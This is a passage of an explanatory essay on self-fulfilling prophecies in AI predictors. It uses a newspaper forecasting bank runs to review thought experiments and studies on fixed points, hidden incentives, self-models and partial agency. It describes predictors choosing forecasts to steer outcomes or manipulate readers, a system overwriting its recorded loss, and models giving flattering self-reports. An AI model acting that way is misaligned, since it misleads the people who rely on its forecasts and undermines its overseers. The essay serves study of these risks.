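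How forecasts are graded could weaken this reward. Suppose that, for the bank whose highest fixed point is 95%, the newspaper printed one of four forecasts at random and graded all four against the same outcome, as FutureWorld does. Suppose it then rewarded each forecast by its score minus the group's average. If some forecasts were 10% and the others 95%, printing 95% would put the 95% forecasts ahead by 1.445 points on average, and printing 10% would put the 10% forecasts ahead by the same amount. Subtracting the average would cancel out the better score available at 95%, and training would reinforce whichever forecast the model already gave more often.

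Finnveden proposed a method that never compares two scores and so seems to involve no selection. Training changes the model at random after each forecast, and makes larger changes after larger errors. He still expected it to end up with fixed points. Such a model would move quickly through forecasts that fail and slowly through forecasts that succeed, so it would spend most of its time where its errors were small, which favours predictable outcomes. In Kosoy's example, a model that always announced B would make no errors and so would never change again.

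### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested which learning methods take advantage of their own influence. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change in an algorithm's data caused by its own behaviour. They call an incentive *hidden* if acting on it would improve the learner's performance but the learner acts as though it would not. They made their two main tests tiny so that a learner would almost certainly act on the incentive if it was not hidden.

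In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes all uncertainty about the first number in the next. Learners trained with ordinary gradient training kept guessing close to zero, as Krueger and colleagues intended.

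They then added *population-based training*, which trains several learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The measure of performance stayed the same, but learners in large populations often began to sacrifice accuracy on the second number to make the first predictable. Shorter intervals made this more common because selection happened more often.

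The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that maximizes only the current reward should therefore defect, although constant cooperation would earn more in the long run. Plain policy-gradient learners defected, while population-based training often produced cooperators.

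Krueger and colleagues traced this to two mechanisms. The first is a longer time horizon. When they replaced the population with a second learning process that maximised total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round. The second is the correlation between a learner's actions in successive rounds. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to be receiving the benefit when selection happens. This explains why population-based training could produce cooperation even when it evaluated learners after every round.

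Correlation between successive moves was enough to cause this drift, even without a population of learners. Krueger and colleagues ran *Q-learning*, which estimates the average reward of each action, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Cooperation usually followed cooperation and defection usually followed defection, so the estimated reward for each move included the effect of the previous one. Ignoring future rewards therefore didn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

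Their simulated news service is closer to the newspaper example. A small neural network predicts which type of article a user will click, and the service shows that type at the top of the page. Seeing an article raises the user's interest in its topic, so the forecast partly confirms itself on later visits. Users who dislike the top article become less likely to return. Across 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Usually only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps.

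Ordinary training changed the users too, because Krueger and colleagues had built the influence into the simulation. Comparing the two methods at equal accuracy is therefore more informative. Population-based training caused less change than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

They also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would get the benefits of its influence. In most settings, this brought the results of both small tests close to those of ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every round. It did not work well in the news simulation.

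These experiments show that adding selection can change how a learner uses its influence even if the measure of performance stays the same. They don't directly test the choice between fixed points. In both small tests, the learner gives up accuracy or reward now to gain more later, which the myopic predictor in the six-step argument would not do. The learners were very simple, and in the prisoner's dilemma each policy was a single number.

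*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later proposal by one of the paper's authors, would extend the work to language models. A consequence-blind system doesn't act on incentives to influence its environment. The proposal reports no results, and it notes that the original tests examine learning methods, whereas a language model has already finished its main training. A tester could explain the prisoner's dilemma in a prompt, but the answer might depend on the wording. She could instead fine-tune the model on the game by reinforcement learning that rewards only the current round. The author would count cooperation after such fine-tuning as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous, though it might merely be imitating people who plan ahead, or it might recognise the test from the published paper.

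### Choosing between honest versions

The selection step requires a method that compares forecasts by the outcomes each one produces. Random search, reinforcement learning and selection among trained models can all do this. Retraining and ordinary gradient training don't, but they lead to self-consistent forecasts if they converge. Kosoy's sampling learner is in this second group, although it drifts towards the predictable outcome.

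Developers could easily combine the two groups. Suppose the newspaper trains two versions of its system at the bank whose highest fixed point is 95%, with outcomes held fixed. The version that starts from calm years settles on a forecast of 10%, and the version that starts from a banking crisis settles on 95%. Both forecasts are honest. The newspaper then tries each version on 200 separate banks and keeps the one with the better average score. If the banks are independent, it keeps the version that started from the crisis about 97% of the time.

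The staff have then supplied the selection that the laboratory story needed, simply by comparing two track records.

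## Does the predictor need a model of itself?

When the newspaper's staff kept the version with the better record, neither version needed a model of itself. Kosoy's learner also drifts towards the predictable outcome without one. But a predictor that gives a self-consistent forecast on its first attempt, before any depositor has reacted, seems to need some way to represent the effects of its own forecast. Maxwell's post on the "dualist" Predict-O-Matic questions whether a trained machine would be able to do this.

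### A machine that is just another object

Maxwell took the word "dualist" from Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate. Maxwell argued that if developers give a learning algorithm data about itself, it looks for patterns in them as it would in any other data. The newspaper's system might learn from the archives that the paper owns a forecasting machine, that the machine is usually right and that depositors read its forecasts. But nothing in the system would identify that machine as the system itself.

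A dualist system still has to account for its own forecast when that forecast affects the answer. Maxwell imagined a machine that represents most of the world coarsely and simulates only the most relevant parts in detail. For a bank run, the most relevant part may be the figure that the forecasting machine is about to give. To predict that figure, the system simulates the machine, which simulates itself in turn, and so on without end. A naive program would run out of computing power, which is useless but not necessarily dangerous. A better program would stop the simulation and use a rough summary instead, such as the machine's past record.

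The summary could still lead to an alarming forecast. If the record shows that the machine's forecasts tend to set off bank runs, the system might forecast another run, and the forecast might come true. Maxwell argued that the system would be extending a pattern in the record and would not have searched for a forecast that would still be true after it was announced.

The system can't use its answer as an input while still working it out, but Demski pointed out that it could guess the answer well because its past answers are fairly regular. Those guesses would become less reliable if acting on them made its answers change quickly.

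### The argument from simplicity

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that training would not leave the machine dualist, because machine learning favours simple models. If the training data contained so much about the machine that it had to model itself, a dualist network would hold the same information twice, once in the machinery that produces its forecasts and once in its description of how the forecasting machine behaves. A network that used the same machinery for both would be simpler, so training should favour it. Such a network would predict what the newspaper's machine will print by running the same calculation it uses to decide what to print.

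Maxwell doubted there would be two copies to merge, because training data are seldom about the model or the algorithm that trains it. He compared the predictor to zip, a file-compression program, which doesn't compress its own source code unusually well just because it "already knows about itself". Maxwell thought a predictor would have to learn about its own workings by observation, much as a neuroscientist has to study the brain even though she has one.

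Hubinger replied that the comparison measures the wrong thing, because learning favours a simple model rather than a short description of the data, and both copies would be in the model. Programmers wrote zip's method by hand, whereas the developers of GPT-2 specified only a general architecture, and training determined nearly everything about how the network predicts. He added that people have good models of themselves even though they have poor models of their brains.

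Maxwell accepted that a network trained on its own outputs would easily learn to predict them, but not that it would therefore recognise itself. An office worker can use the same knowledge to predict how two staplers will behave without thinking they are the same stapler. A predictor could likewise use its own machinery to simulate the newspaper's machine without representing the two as identical. Maxwell suggested that he and Hubinger now agreed, but Hubinger said they did not.

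They did not settle how strongly training favours shared machinery, or whether sharing it would lead to self-recognition. Hubinger's argument also depends on the data. If the developers train the system only on records from before the newspaper had a forecasting machine, the system has little reason to model itself. Finnveden agreed with Maxwell that offline training would produce a fairly dualist machine.

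Even shared machinery would not guarantee a fixed point. A network with a limited number of processing steps can't fit a complete run of itself inside one run, so it would have to use a shortened version. For example, it might estimate the forecast it would give if it ignored its own influence, then work out how depositors would respond. If the estimate was 70%, the system would print 72%. That is one step towards the fixed point at 90%, which would take many more steps to reach.

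### Fixed points without self-awareness

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell described ways even a dualist machine could reach a fixed point. In one, machine A has no representation of itself, but its data suggest that machine B, a predictor at a rival newspaper, is always right. A forecasts by drafting a story about the coming week and revising whatever seems implausible.

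Depositors are certain to consult B, so a plausible story has to include B's forecast, and that forecast has to match what happens next. Suppose B announces 70% in the first draft. Depositors' response would raise the risk to 72%, so A changes B's announcement to 72%. Further revisions move the figure along the same path as retraining until it settles at 90%, but A makes them all while preparing a single forecast.

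When a reader asked Maxwell to spell out this argument, he found a gap in it and said, "I don't think this would happen for sure." Changing B's forecast to match the outcome makes one part of the story more plausible but can make another part less plausible, because depositors would react differently to the new forecast. A search that accepts only improvements could therefore get stuck. Maxwell still thought fixed points would be among the most plausible stories, so a good search would tend to find them.

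He then suggested a version using *beam search*, which develops many drafts in parallel and discards the least probable. B could give a different answer in each of a million drafts. The search would keep only those in which B's forecast came true.

A preference among the surviving drafts could arise when A picks one, though Maxwell didn't say that the search would prefer any of them. Take the bank whose highest fixed point is 95%, and suppose A considers B equally likely to announce 10% or 95%. The bank has a 0.95 probability of suffering a run if B announces 95%, and a 0.90 probability of surviving if B announces 10%. The most probable story is therefore the one in which B announces 95% and the run happens. If A outputs the single most probable story, the selection step would hold without a self-model or feedback training.

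A consistent story may still be false. If B actually announces 10% and nobody reads A's forecast, the bank will probably survive and A's forecast of a run will probably be wrong. A's story can be self-fulfilling only if A's own output influences depositors. In the simplest such case, B is A, described in the data as if it were another machine.

Another route starts from the endless regress. Suppose a machine underestimates its computing power, so it simulates a smaller version of itself, which simulates a smaller one still, until the smallest version crashes. The version above it predicts what will happen if the newspaper prints nothing. The next version up predicts what will happen if the newspaper prints that prediction, and so on to the top. Maxwell described each level as a step closer to a fixed point.

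That is true at the bank, but in the levee town the levels would alternate between 80% and 20%, so the machine's answer would depend on whether the number of levels was odd or even.

Operators who keep asking the same question produce such a sequence with real announcements, and a machine that predicted the sequence might announce the final figure immediately. Maxwell saw a possible safeguard in detailed forecasts, which would describe the sequence and might allow people to avoid an unwanted outcome. A newspaper that printed only "90%" would not give its readers that warning.

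These routes allow a weaker assumption in the self-modelling step. The machine has to represent a forecast and how people respond to it, but not that the forecast is its own.

### A crude self-model that makes itself accurate

Maxwell gave his prize to the commenter Bunthut, whose example is a machine with a very simple model of itself. The machine represents "the metal box on your desk" as something that always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy will lead to the most paperclips, but it does not represent that it is the box.

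The owner asks how likely her digital records are to survive for a hundred years. That depends on how carefully she protects them, which in turn depends on what the box tells her. The machine therefore uses its model of the box to predict what the box will say. If her records are insecure, she will keep more on paper and need more paperclips, so the machine predicts that the box will announce the lowest probability that would still be correct after she heard it. Because that probability would be correct, the machine gives it as its answer.

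The machine has no goal involving paperclips, and its answer is honest, but anyone watching would see it give whichever correct answer produces the most paperclips. Bunthut's machine also avoids the regress, because it never simulates itself in detail. Its crude picture of itself is accurate because it relies on that picture when choosing what to say.

The bank example shows how some crude self-models can confirm themselves. Suppose the newspaper's system models the paper's machine as always printing the highest figure that will prove correct. It predicts that the machine will print 90%, calculates a 90% risk on that basis, and prints 90%. If it modeled the machine as always printing the lowest correct figure, it would print 10%. Every later forecast would match whichever model the system used, so the record would never contradict that model.

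A self-model would fail if it predicted a forecast that wasn't a fixed point. If the system expected the paper to print 30%, it would calculate a 25% risk and print that, so the expectation would be wrong. Experience can therefore eliminate self-models that predict inconsistent forecasts, but it can't choose among those that predict different fixed points. The surviving rule could lead to panic, calm or paperclips, and it wouldn't necessarily select the fixed point with the best score.

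Bunthut did not explain why a machine would form such a strange belief. A few months earlier, in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes had considered a related case in which an oracle believes that the oracle it reads about in the news is manipulative. He thought this extremely unlikely, because the error would be oddly specific and have no obvious source. But fiction and commentary about AI contain many manipulative machines, so a system trained on human writing would encounter the idea. If it came to see itself this way, the belief could persist without further evidence.

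### Building a predictor that does not know it exists

Byrnes proposed deliberately designing for the dualism that Maxwell expected by default. He called a system *self-unaware* if its picture of the world gives no special status to itself, its parts or the consequences of its outputs. Such a system might be running on a supercomputer in Mexico and read that an AI project is using that computer, but it would not conclude that it was the project. Byrnes argued that no amount of third-person information gives a system a first-person perspective.

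Byrnes wanted to remove the system's self-knowledge by keeping facts such as "I wrote 0 into register X" out of its model of the world. He expected this to prevent deliberate manipulation, because a system can plan to influence people through its answers only if it represents the answers as its own actions and knows what they cause. The alternative was to remove every trace of the system's influence from its data, which he agreed would be very difficult.

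A self-unaware system could still learn about itself from the news. If it helped researchers find a cure for cancer, it would later read about itself as the famous oracle in Mexico and try to predict what that oracle would do. Byrnes saw no reason to expect these predictions to match the system's actual outputs. As a precaution, he suggested asking the system how people without access to an AI oracle would solve a problem.

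One commenter doubted that anyone could build such a system. A predictor that affects the world can often predict it better if it models its own effects, so the commenter expected two of Byrnes's three examples, a descendant of GPT-2 and a brain-like algorithm, to develop self-models. The commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safer, but saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would be self-unaware.

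Byrnes's remaining example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that searches for the simplest program that predicts its data. He had presented it as clearly self-unaware but withdrew that claim after the exchange. The program it finds might have a self-model even if the search itself has none.

Another commenter pointed to evolution, which has no self-knowledge but still produces organisms that preserve themselves, because those organisms survive. Byrnes accepted that a process can repeat whatever happened to work without any foresight, but he considered this much less dangerous than planning. His proposal therefore targets systems that plan. It would not stop Kosoy's drift or prevent the newspaper's staff from choosing the version that causes more predictable outcomes.

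Byrnes replaced the proposal within weeks. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, he wrote that removing reflective information might make a system worse at modelling the world, because a record of how it reached its beliefs seems useful. He now thought that developers could build a safe oracle without making it self-unaware if they followed other constraints, such as fixing the training data in advance and leaving the model unchanged after training. He later added a note that this direction no longer excited him.

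He also doubted whether self-unawareness would last. An advanced system with enough general knowledge and some information about how it worked could infer that it was an AI system, and then that people probably read its answers, even if its developers had removed every record of earlier conversations. Self-unawareness would therefore be hardest to maintain in the most capable predictors. Byrnes told Maxwell that a system known to remain self-unaware however capable it became would be a giant leap towards solving AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

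### What language models can predict about themselves

In 2019, Maxwell knew of no machine learning system that had developed introspection spontaneously. Researchers have since tested whether language models can predict or describe their own behaviour. Many of the tests look for *privileged access*, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

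Some results suggest that language models use knowledge of themselves to predict their own outputs. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict, without reasoning first, one of the first ten words of the answer they would give to a prompt. The models scored between 38% and 60%. In another task, they predicted which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning about it. Across the tasks, models generally predicted their own outputs better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The researchers chose questions on which models' answers varied widely, so that knowing what AI systems usually say would be less help.

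Naphade and colleagues also tested whether self-prediction could arise without specific training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to begin its answers to 500 questions with labels chosen at random from a set of 50. They then asked it what its first or second word would be, a type of question absent from its training. The model became better at predicting the labels. It may have carried over the association between each question and its label, which is how they explain the result. This resembles the sharing that Hubinger expected, since one learned association produces both the answer and the prediction of the answer, but it doesn't show that the model recognises itself.

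*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another example, from work by Betley and colleagues. A model trained on insecure code could state that the code it wrote was insecure, although nobody had trained it to describe its habits.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found much less self-knowledge when they asked about behaviour across many situations. They compared 12 models on nine evaluations, counting versions with and without reasoning as separate models. One evaluation measured how often a model gives up a correct answer in each academic subject when the user objects. The table shows how well different sources predicted a model's rates, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one.

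| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a general description | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general from that description | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 |
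| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models shown the exact questions predicted their own behaviour only slightly better than they predicted other models' behaviour, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.25. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at describing themselves, although a small improvement could have gone undetected. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models mostly draw on a general picture of AI assistants. Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves, understating harmful behaviour.

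In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested 18 models on questions about their own outputs. In one example, they inserted a misleading fact into a simple arithmetic problem. This changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models predicted that the insertion would not change their answers.

Reinforcement learning improved average performance on such questions in three families of models. But a model trained to explain its own behaviour did not consistently do better than a different model trained to explain the same behaviour. The stronger Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, though self-prediction had an advantage in one other pair of models.

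The results differ partly because the studies tested different kinds of self-knowledge. Naphade and colleagues mostly asked about a model's response to a single prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many prompts. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the computation that produces a response can represent a property of that response, but that no single computation represents the model's habits across situations. A forecast about one bank is a response to a single prompt, so the more favourable results are closer to the newspaper's case.

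Even a model's advantage at predicting its own behaviour on single prompts has more than one explanation. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour and found that they outperformed other models trained on the same information. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that Binder and colleagues acknowledged the models might be simulating their own processing, which again fits Hubinger's picture. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites another explanation, which is that a model best predicts models similar to it and is most similar to itself.

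A correct self-report may also come from clues that an outside observer could see. Language models have a *temperature* setting that controls how random their word choices are, and in one experiment a model correctly reported its own setting. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compares such reports with guesses by models that see only the prompt and the resulting sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the model reporting on itself was no more accurate than an outside observer.

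Other experiments test whether a model can detect changes inside itself. Researchers add a pattern associated with some concept to the model's internal activity and ask whether it notices anything. Singh and colleagues added a control in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four models often reported internal tampering here too, which suggests they were detecting something unusual rather than monitoring their internal states.

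### How much self-knowledge is enough?

The self-modelling step doesn't require introspection in this strict sense. Byrnes made a similar point to Maxwell, distinguishing a system's knowledge that it exists and can affect the world from an understanding of its own thoughts. To make a self-consistent forecast about the bank, the system needs a rough estimate of the figure it will print, the information that depositors will read it, and a model of how they will respond.

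The studies of language models mostly test whether a model can predict its own output. None of them tests whether a model allows for the effect of its forecast on the outcome, so they don't show whether current models carry out the self-modelling step.

The thought experiments suggest that a predictor could learn to steer without privileged access to itself. A model can estimate its own forecast from a general picture of AI forecasters, as Bunthut's machine does. The estimate doesn't have to be precise. If the newspaper's system expects to print 20%, it calculates a risk of about 16% and prints that instead, which is closer to the fixed point at 10%. Near 60%, though, a small error in the estimate can decide whether the forecasts move towards 10% or 90%.

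Language models may have difficulty recognising themselves. Blandfort and Pawar cite studies in which models identified their own writing more often than expected by chance, but also a study of ten models that rarely did. However, the newspaper's staff could state in the prompt that the answer will appear on tomorrow's front page. The system would then only have to estimate how readers would react.

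Developers could also train a model to predict itself, but the training might change the behaviour it was learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar found this when they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but these partly described how they had behaved before training. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because an accurate self-description must stay accurate after the model learns it. The effect may sometimes be small. When Zeng and colleagues updated the records during training to match the model's current behaviour, the results did not differ significantly from those with the original records.

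## When does favouring some forecasts amount to pursuing a goal?

A predictor that can estimate its own forecast and its readers' response has enough information to steer. Whether it steers depends on why it gives one forecast rather than another. The same sequence, in which the newspaper's system prints an alarming forecast and the bank fails, could happen for quite different reasons.

### Drift, choice and planning

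Sometimes the system causes a bank run without choosing to, as when retraining settles on a forecast of 90% only because it began during a banking crisis. The system could instead compare what each forecast would cause, and print 100% because that forecast has the best expected score. It can make this choice separately for each question and so remain myopic.

To plan across forecasts, the system must give up accuracy now for accuracy later. Suppose that this week's risk of a run is 10% whatever the paper prints, but that if it prints 40% or more, the regulator will cap withdrawals next week, cutting that week's risk from 30% to 2%. Under the quadratic rule, honest forecasts score 0.82 this week and 0.58 next week, or 1.40 in total. Printing 40% lowers this week's score to 0.64, but an honest forecast next week then scores 0.96, for a total of 1.60. A planner would therefore print 40% instead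 of the 10% that a myopic predictor would print.

Which of these systems count as agents depends on the definition. Byrnes (2019), in *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions*, calls a system a goal-seeking agent if it applies its model of the world to its own output and chooses that output partly for its predicted effects. The planner and the system that prints 100% to improve a single score both fit this definition, but a system that only drifts does not.

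Two years later, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes proposed a different criterion. He asked whether any step in a computation is more likely to happen because of what it will cause outside the algorithm. A system can meet this condition without foresight. For example, a robot meets it by repeating a movement that earned a reward, even if it has no model of the world. A newspaper system that learned through reinforcement learning to print 100% would meet it too, even without representing why that forecast scores well.

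Kosoy's learner, which drifts towards announcing B, still seems to fall outside both definitions. It moves towards B whenever B happens, whatever it announced, whereas reinforcement learning credits the particular forecast that the system announced.

Choosing a forecast for its effects therefore counts as agency, but drift does not, however bad its results. The goal behind such a choice may extend no further than one score, in which case the system has no reason to protect its influence over next week's forecasts. It can still adapt faster than a drifting system. If it learns that depositors have started ignoring headlines about risk but respond to headlines about interest rates, it can change its forecasts at once, while a drifting system has to wait for new outcomes to shift its forecasts.

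### The message from the GPU factory

In 2019 Byrnes and interstice debated whether a text predictor would start to plan. Byrnes imagined a system that learns by filling in missing words. He placed it in what he called an interactive environment, where its later inputs depend on its earlier outputs. Developers might create such an environment deliberately, by asking the system to name a promising solar-cell material and then giving it articles about that material. They might also create one by accident, if they reacted to its predictions.

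In the accidental case, the system comes to believe that a certain "prediction" will change its input. The prediction is a plea from a machine trapped in a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI systems, saying that it will suffer unless it receives the input 0. If the people watching respond, a long run of zeros will follow. The system then has to complete a sentence about a new EU law. It could predict an ordinary continuation, or the plea followed by zeros. The plea is almost certainly the wrong continuation, but the zeros after it would be very easy to predict, so Byrnes thought the system might rate the second option as more probable overall.

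interstice, who paraphrased the plea as "Help I'm stuck in a GPU Factory", replied that gradient descent would discourage it. To see why, suppose that the system's loss on ordinary text averages 3 per word, so that the next 100 words cost 300. Suppose the plea takes 12 words that cost 15 each, and the 88 zeros that follow cost 0.1 each. The total is then only 189, so a planner would write the plea. But gradient descent grades each word separately. At each of the 12 words, it makes the plea less likely, because something else appeared. When the zeros arrive, it makes the system better at predicting zeros, but gives the plea no credit for having brought them about.

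Byrnes had made much the same argument a few weeks earlier. He replied that a system might search for easy data as a side effect of habits that training rewards, without claiming that training rewards the search itself. To predict the next word, a system has to work out what kind of passage it is in. A television viewer who realises that a commercial break is starting can predict the next frame and also roughly what the next few minutes will contain. Even the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word after it. Training also favours looking for patterns and causes in all the available data, which may include information about the system's own processing. A system with all these habits might compare whole stories about the future, including the effects of its own output, and pick the most coherent one.

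For the habits to produce manipulation, the system also has to make a mistake. In the solar-cell case, suppose the system considers "pyrite" the most likely answer, but articles about pyrite are confusing and so seem improbable. It then learns that answering "pyrite" will lead to such an article. It ought to conclude that a confusing article is now likely. If it concludes instead that "pyrite" is unlikely, it will answer "hematite", whose articles are clear, and so choose its answer partly for what comes next. interstice pointed out that this reasoning is inconsistent. Byrnes agreed, but noted that people often reason this way, as when they reject a premise because they find its consequences bizarre.

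A system can produce a similar result without faulty reasoning if it outputs the single most probable text. Suppose it assigns a 60% chance to "pyrite" followed by one of 100 equally likely articles, and a 40% chance to "hematite" followed by one standard article. Each complete pyrite text has a probability of 0.6%, while the hematite text has 40%, so the system answers "hematite". As a remedy, interstice proposed drawing a text at random from the distribution, which would give "pyrite" 60% of the time.

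interstice's argument needs training to grade each word on its own, and to cover enough situations to remove the habit. It doesn't need a system that ignores the future. It stops working if developers use reinforcement learning to score whole passages for accuracy, because the plea would then share the credit for the zeros.

Byrnes's argument requires more assumptions. The system must believe that its output affects its later input, judge whole stories at once, and draw the inference in the wrong direction. Training must also fail to correct this error, even though it makes next-word predictions worse. That failure is most plausible in a situation the system first encounters after training. Demski, commenting on the exchange, saw reasons for a system to look ahead, such as searching for explanations of what it had already read, but he was not convinced that training would encourage strategic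 behaviour. By 2021 Byrnes regarded the problem as one of many possible reasoning errors, and expected it to fade as a system learned to monitor its own thinking.

The mistake would also be a poor basis for a lasting goal. When a commenter asked what the system would be manipulating people *towards*, Byrnes said he wasn't sure and kept changing his mind. A system that makes this mistake chooses some outputs for their effects, and so meets his 2019 definition, but those effects need not serve any consistent goal.

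### Three meanings of myopia

Some people deny that language models are myopic, because a model has to look ahead to choose between "a" and "an". In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, the pseudonymous janus (2023) distinguishes several properties that are all called myopia. A model is *cognitively* myopic if it doesn't think about the future when it predicts. It is *value* myopic if it aims only at accuracy on the next word. It is *consequence-blind* if it takes no account of what its outputs cause. According to janus, ordinary language-model training encourages only consequence-blindness, because the training text doesn't depend on what the model does. This assumption fails when the training text includes text that AI systems wrote.

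The claim about value myopia rests on how transformers, the standard design for language models, reuse calculations from earlier words when predicting later ones. Training therefore adjusts the calculations at each word to help with the whole passage, and janus concluded that a model will sacrifice some accuracy on the next word to predict later words more accurately. A commenter asked whether a model with unlimited capacity would still do this. Another reader of janus's post thought it would not, and attributed the trade-off to limited capacity for calculation.

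In the newspaper case, a model might use some of its capacity while reading the opening sentence of an archived article to prepare for a figure in the last paragraph, which would make its prediction of the second sentence slightly worse. Like the planner in the regulator case, the model would give up accuracy now for accuracy later, but it can't change what the article says. It could steer only if it lost its consequence-blindness.

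Proposals to use predictors safely rely on this distinction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats language models as predictive models of the world and proposes to get useful work from them by careful conditioning. This means giving the model a context in which the most likely continuation is what the user needs. For example, a user might supply the opening of a report by a panel of distinguished economists and let the model predict the rest. This works only if the model continues the text as it would probably go. A model that chose its early sentences to make the later ones easier to predict would be changing the report it was supposed to predict.

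The assumption is therefore a form of myopia, but it doesn't limit how far ahead the model can think. *Open Problems in Myopia* defines a suitable version for agents that imitate people. A *time-limited myopic* agent gives no weight to future reward, so it never imitates badly now to make later imitation easier. This definition excludes the planner in the regulator case, but not a predictor that prints 100% at the original bank, because that forecast earns its higher score on the same question.

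### Agents that use only some of their influence

Demski gave a more general account in *Partial Agency* (2019). A partial agent pursues an objective through some channels of influence but not others. For example, a person with a false belief revises it, although changing the facts would also make it true. She does change the facts when they don't match her wishes, and keeps the wishes. Demski's other examples include an AI system that respects its off switch and doesn't manipulate the people around it.

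The game of chicken in game theory has the same structure. Two drivers head towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver with a reputation for going straight does well, because her opponents expect it and swerve. But in the standard equilibrium, each driver picks the best response to the other's habits and ignores how her own habits shape them. A predictor that holds the outcome fixed while it adjusts its forecast ignores its own influence in the same way.

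Demski found it puzzling that partial agents exist, because selection favours whatever gets the best results, so a system that used every channel should outcompete them. He tentatively suggested that learning usually produces partial agents by default because of free riders, which he called parasites.

In the regulator case, for example, suppose the newspaper's system contains two rules. The manipulative rule forecasts 40% in the first week, which triggers the cap, and 2% in the second. The honest rule forecasts 10% in the first week and, once the cap is in place, also 2% in the second. Only the manipulative rule loses accuracy by triggering the cap, but both rules benefit from the cap in the second week. Over the two weeks, the manipulative rule scores 1.60 and the honest rule 1.78.

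Suppose also that the system weighs the rules by Bayes's theorem, prints the forecast of whichever has more weight, and starts with 99% of the weight on the manipulative rule. After about twenty such fortnights, the honest rule would typically have more weight. The paper would then print 10%, and the regulator would stop imposing the cap. The total score would fall from 1.60 to 1.40, even though each update favoured the more accurate rule.

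One commenter thought that partial agency arises because learning algorithms treat their examples as independent. Demski replied that Solomonoff induction makes no such assumption and still has free riders, because it grades every hypothesis on the same outcomes regardless of which one controlled the forecast.

The experiments by Krueger and his co-authors fit this account well. In their two small tests, population-based training lost most of its effect when the benefits of each learner's influence went to other learners.

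Free riders remove influence only when it makes forecasts less accurate. At the original bank, if the paper prints 100%, the true risk is 94.6%, and a rival rule that forecasts 94.6% will slowly gain weight. But if the paper prints 90%, the true risk is also 90%, and no rival can do better. A rule that forecasts 10% would score −0.46. Demski's argument therefore counts against long-term plans and exaggerated forecasts, but not against honest, self-fulfilling forecasts.

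Demski also acknowledged limits to the argument. A system that optimises intelligently might arise inside the predictor during training, and free riders might not know enough to exploit its strategy. Such a system could also give myopic answers throughout training while having aims that extended much further. A commenter added that a full agent might be simpler than a partial one, and so easier for learning to find. Demski replied that a theory could study what learning favours in the long run separately from what it is likely to find early on.

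Wei Dai objected that myopia doesn't guarantee that a system will change only its beliefs. Training might produce a system that aims to minimize the recorded loss. It would answer well until it found an output that exploited a flaw in the computer and let it overwrite the stored answer. Such a system optimizes only for the current question but still changes the facts to fit its forecast. Another commenter thought training was unlikely to produce such a system, because its goal requires a detailed model of the computer. Demski agreed with Dai that myopia may be a weaker condition than changing only beliefs.

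Byrnes suggested in 2021 that ordinary gradient training gives some protection here, because it calculates how the loss depends on the program's intended operations, and a hardware fault is not one of them. A system that stumbled on a trick relying on such a fault would be as likely to drop it as to keep it, whereas a system trained by trial and error would keep the trick and improve it.

Partial agency can also backfire. A commenter on Demski's later notes about the parable gave the example of a learner that controls two numbers, x and y, and affects the quantity

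f(x, y) = 1 − 2^(−xy).

The learner gains credit whenever it raises f by changing x, and loses none by changing y. It starts with x = 10 and y = 1, where f is about 0.999, almost its highest possible value. It then switches y to −1, which drops f to −1,023, and moves x to −10, which restores f to 0.999. It has gained about 1,024 points for reversing a drop that it caused. It can switch y back and repeat this indefinitely, without ever raising f above its starting value.

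The newspaper would face this problem if it rewarded its system for each *improvement* in accuracy. The system could make yesterday's forecast wrong by unsettling the depositors, and then be rewarded for correcting it. Ordinary training grades the accuracy of each forecast and gives no extra reward for corrections. The example applies better to a prediction market, where, as in the parable, a trader can profit from a surprise that she causes. Demski had raised a similar possibility in his notes, but said he didn't particularly trust his own reasoning about it.

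### Tests that tell agents from predictors

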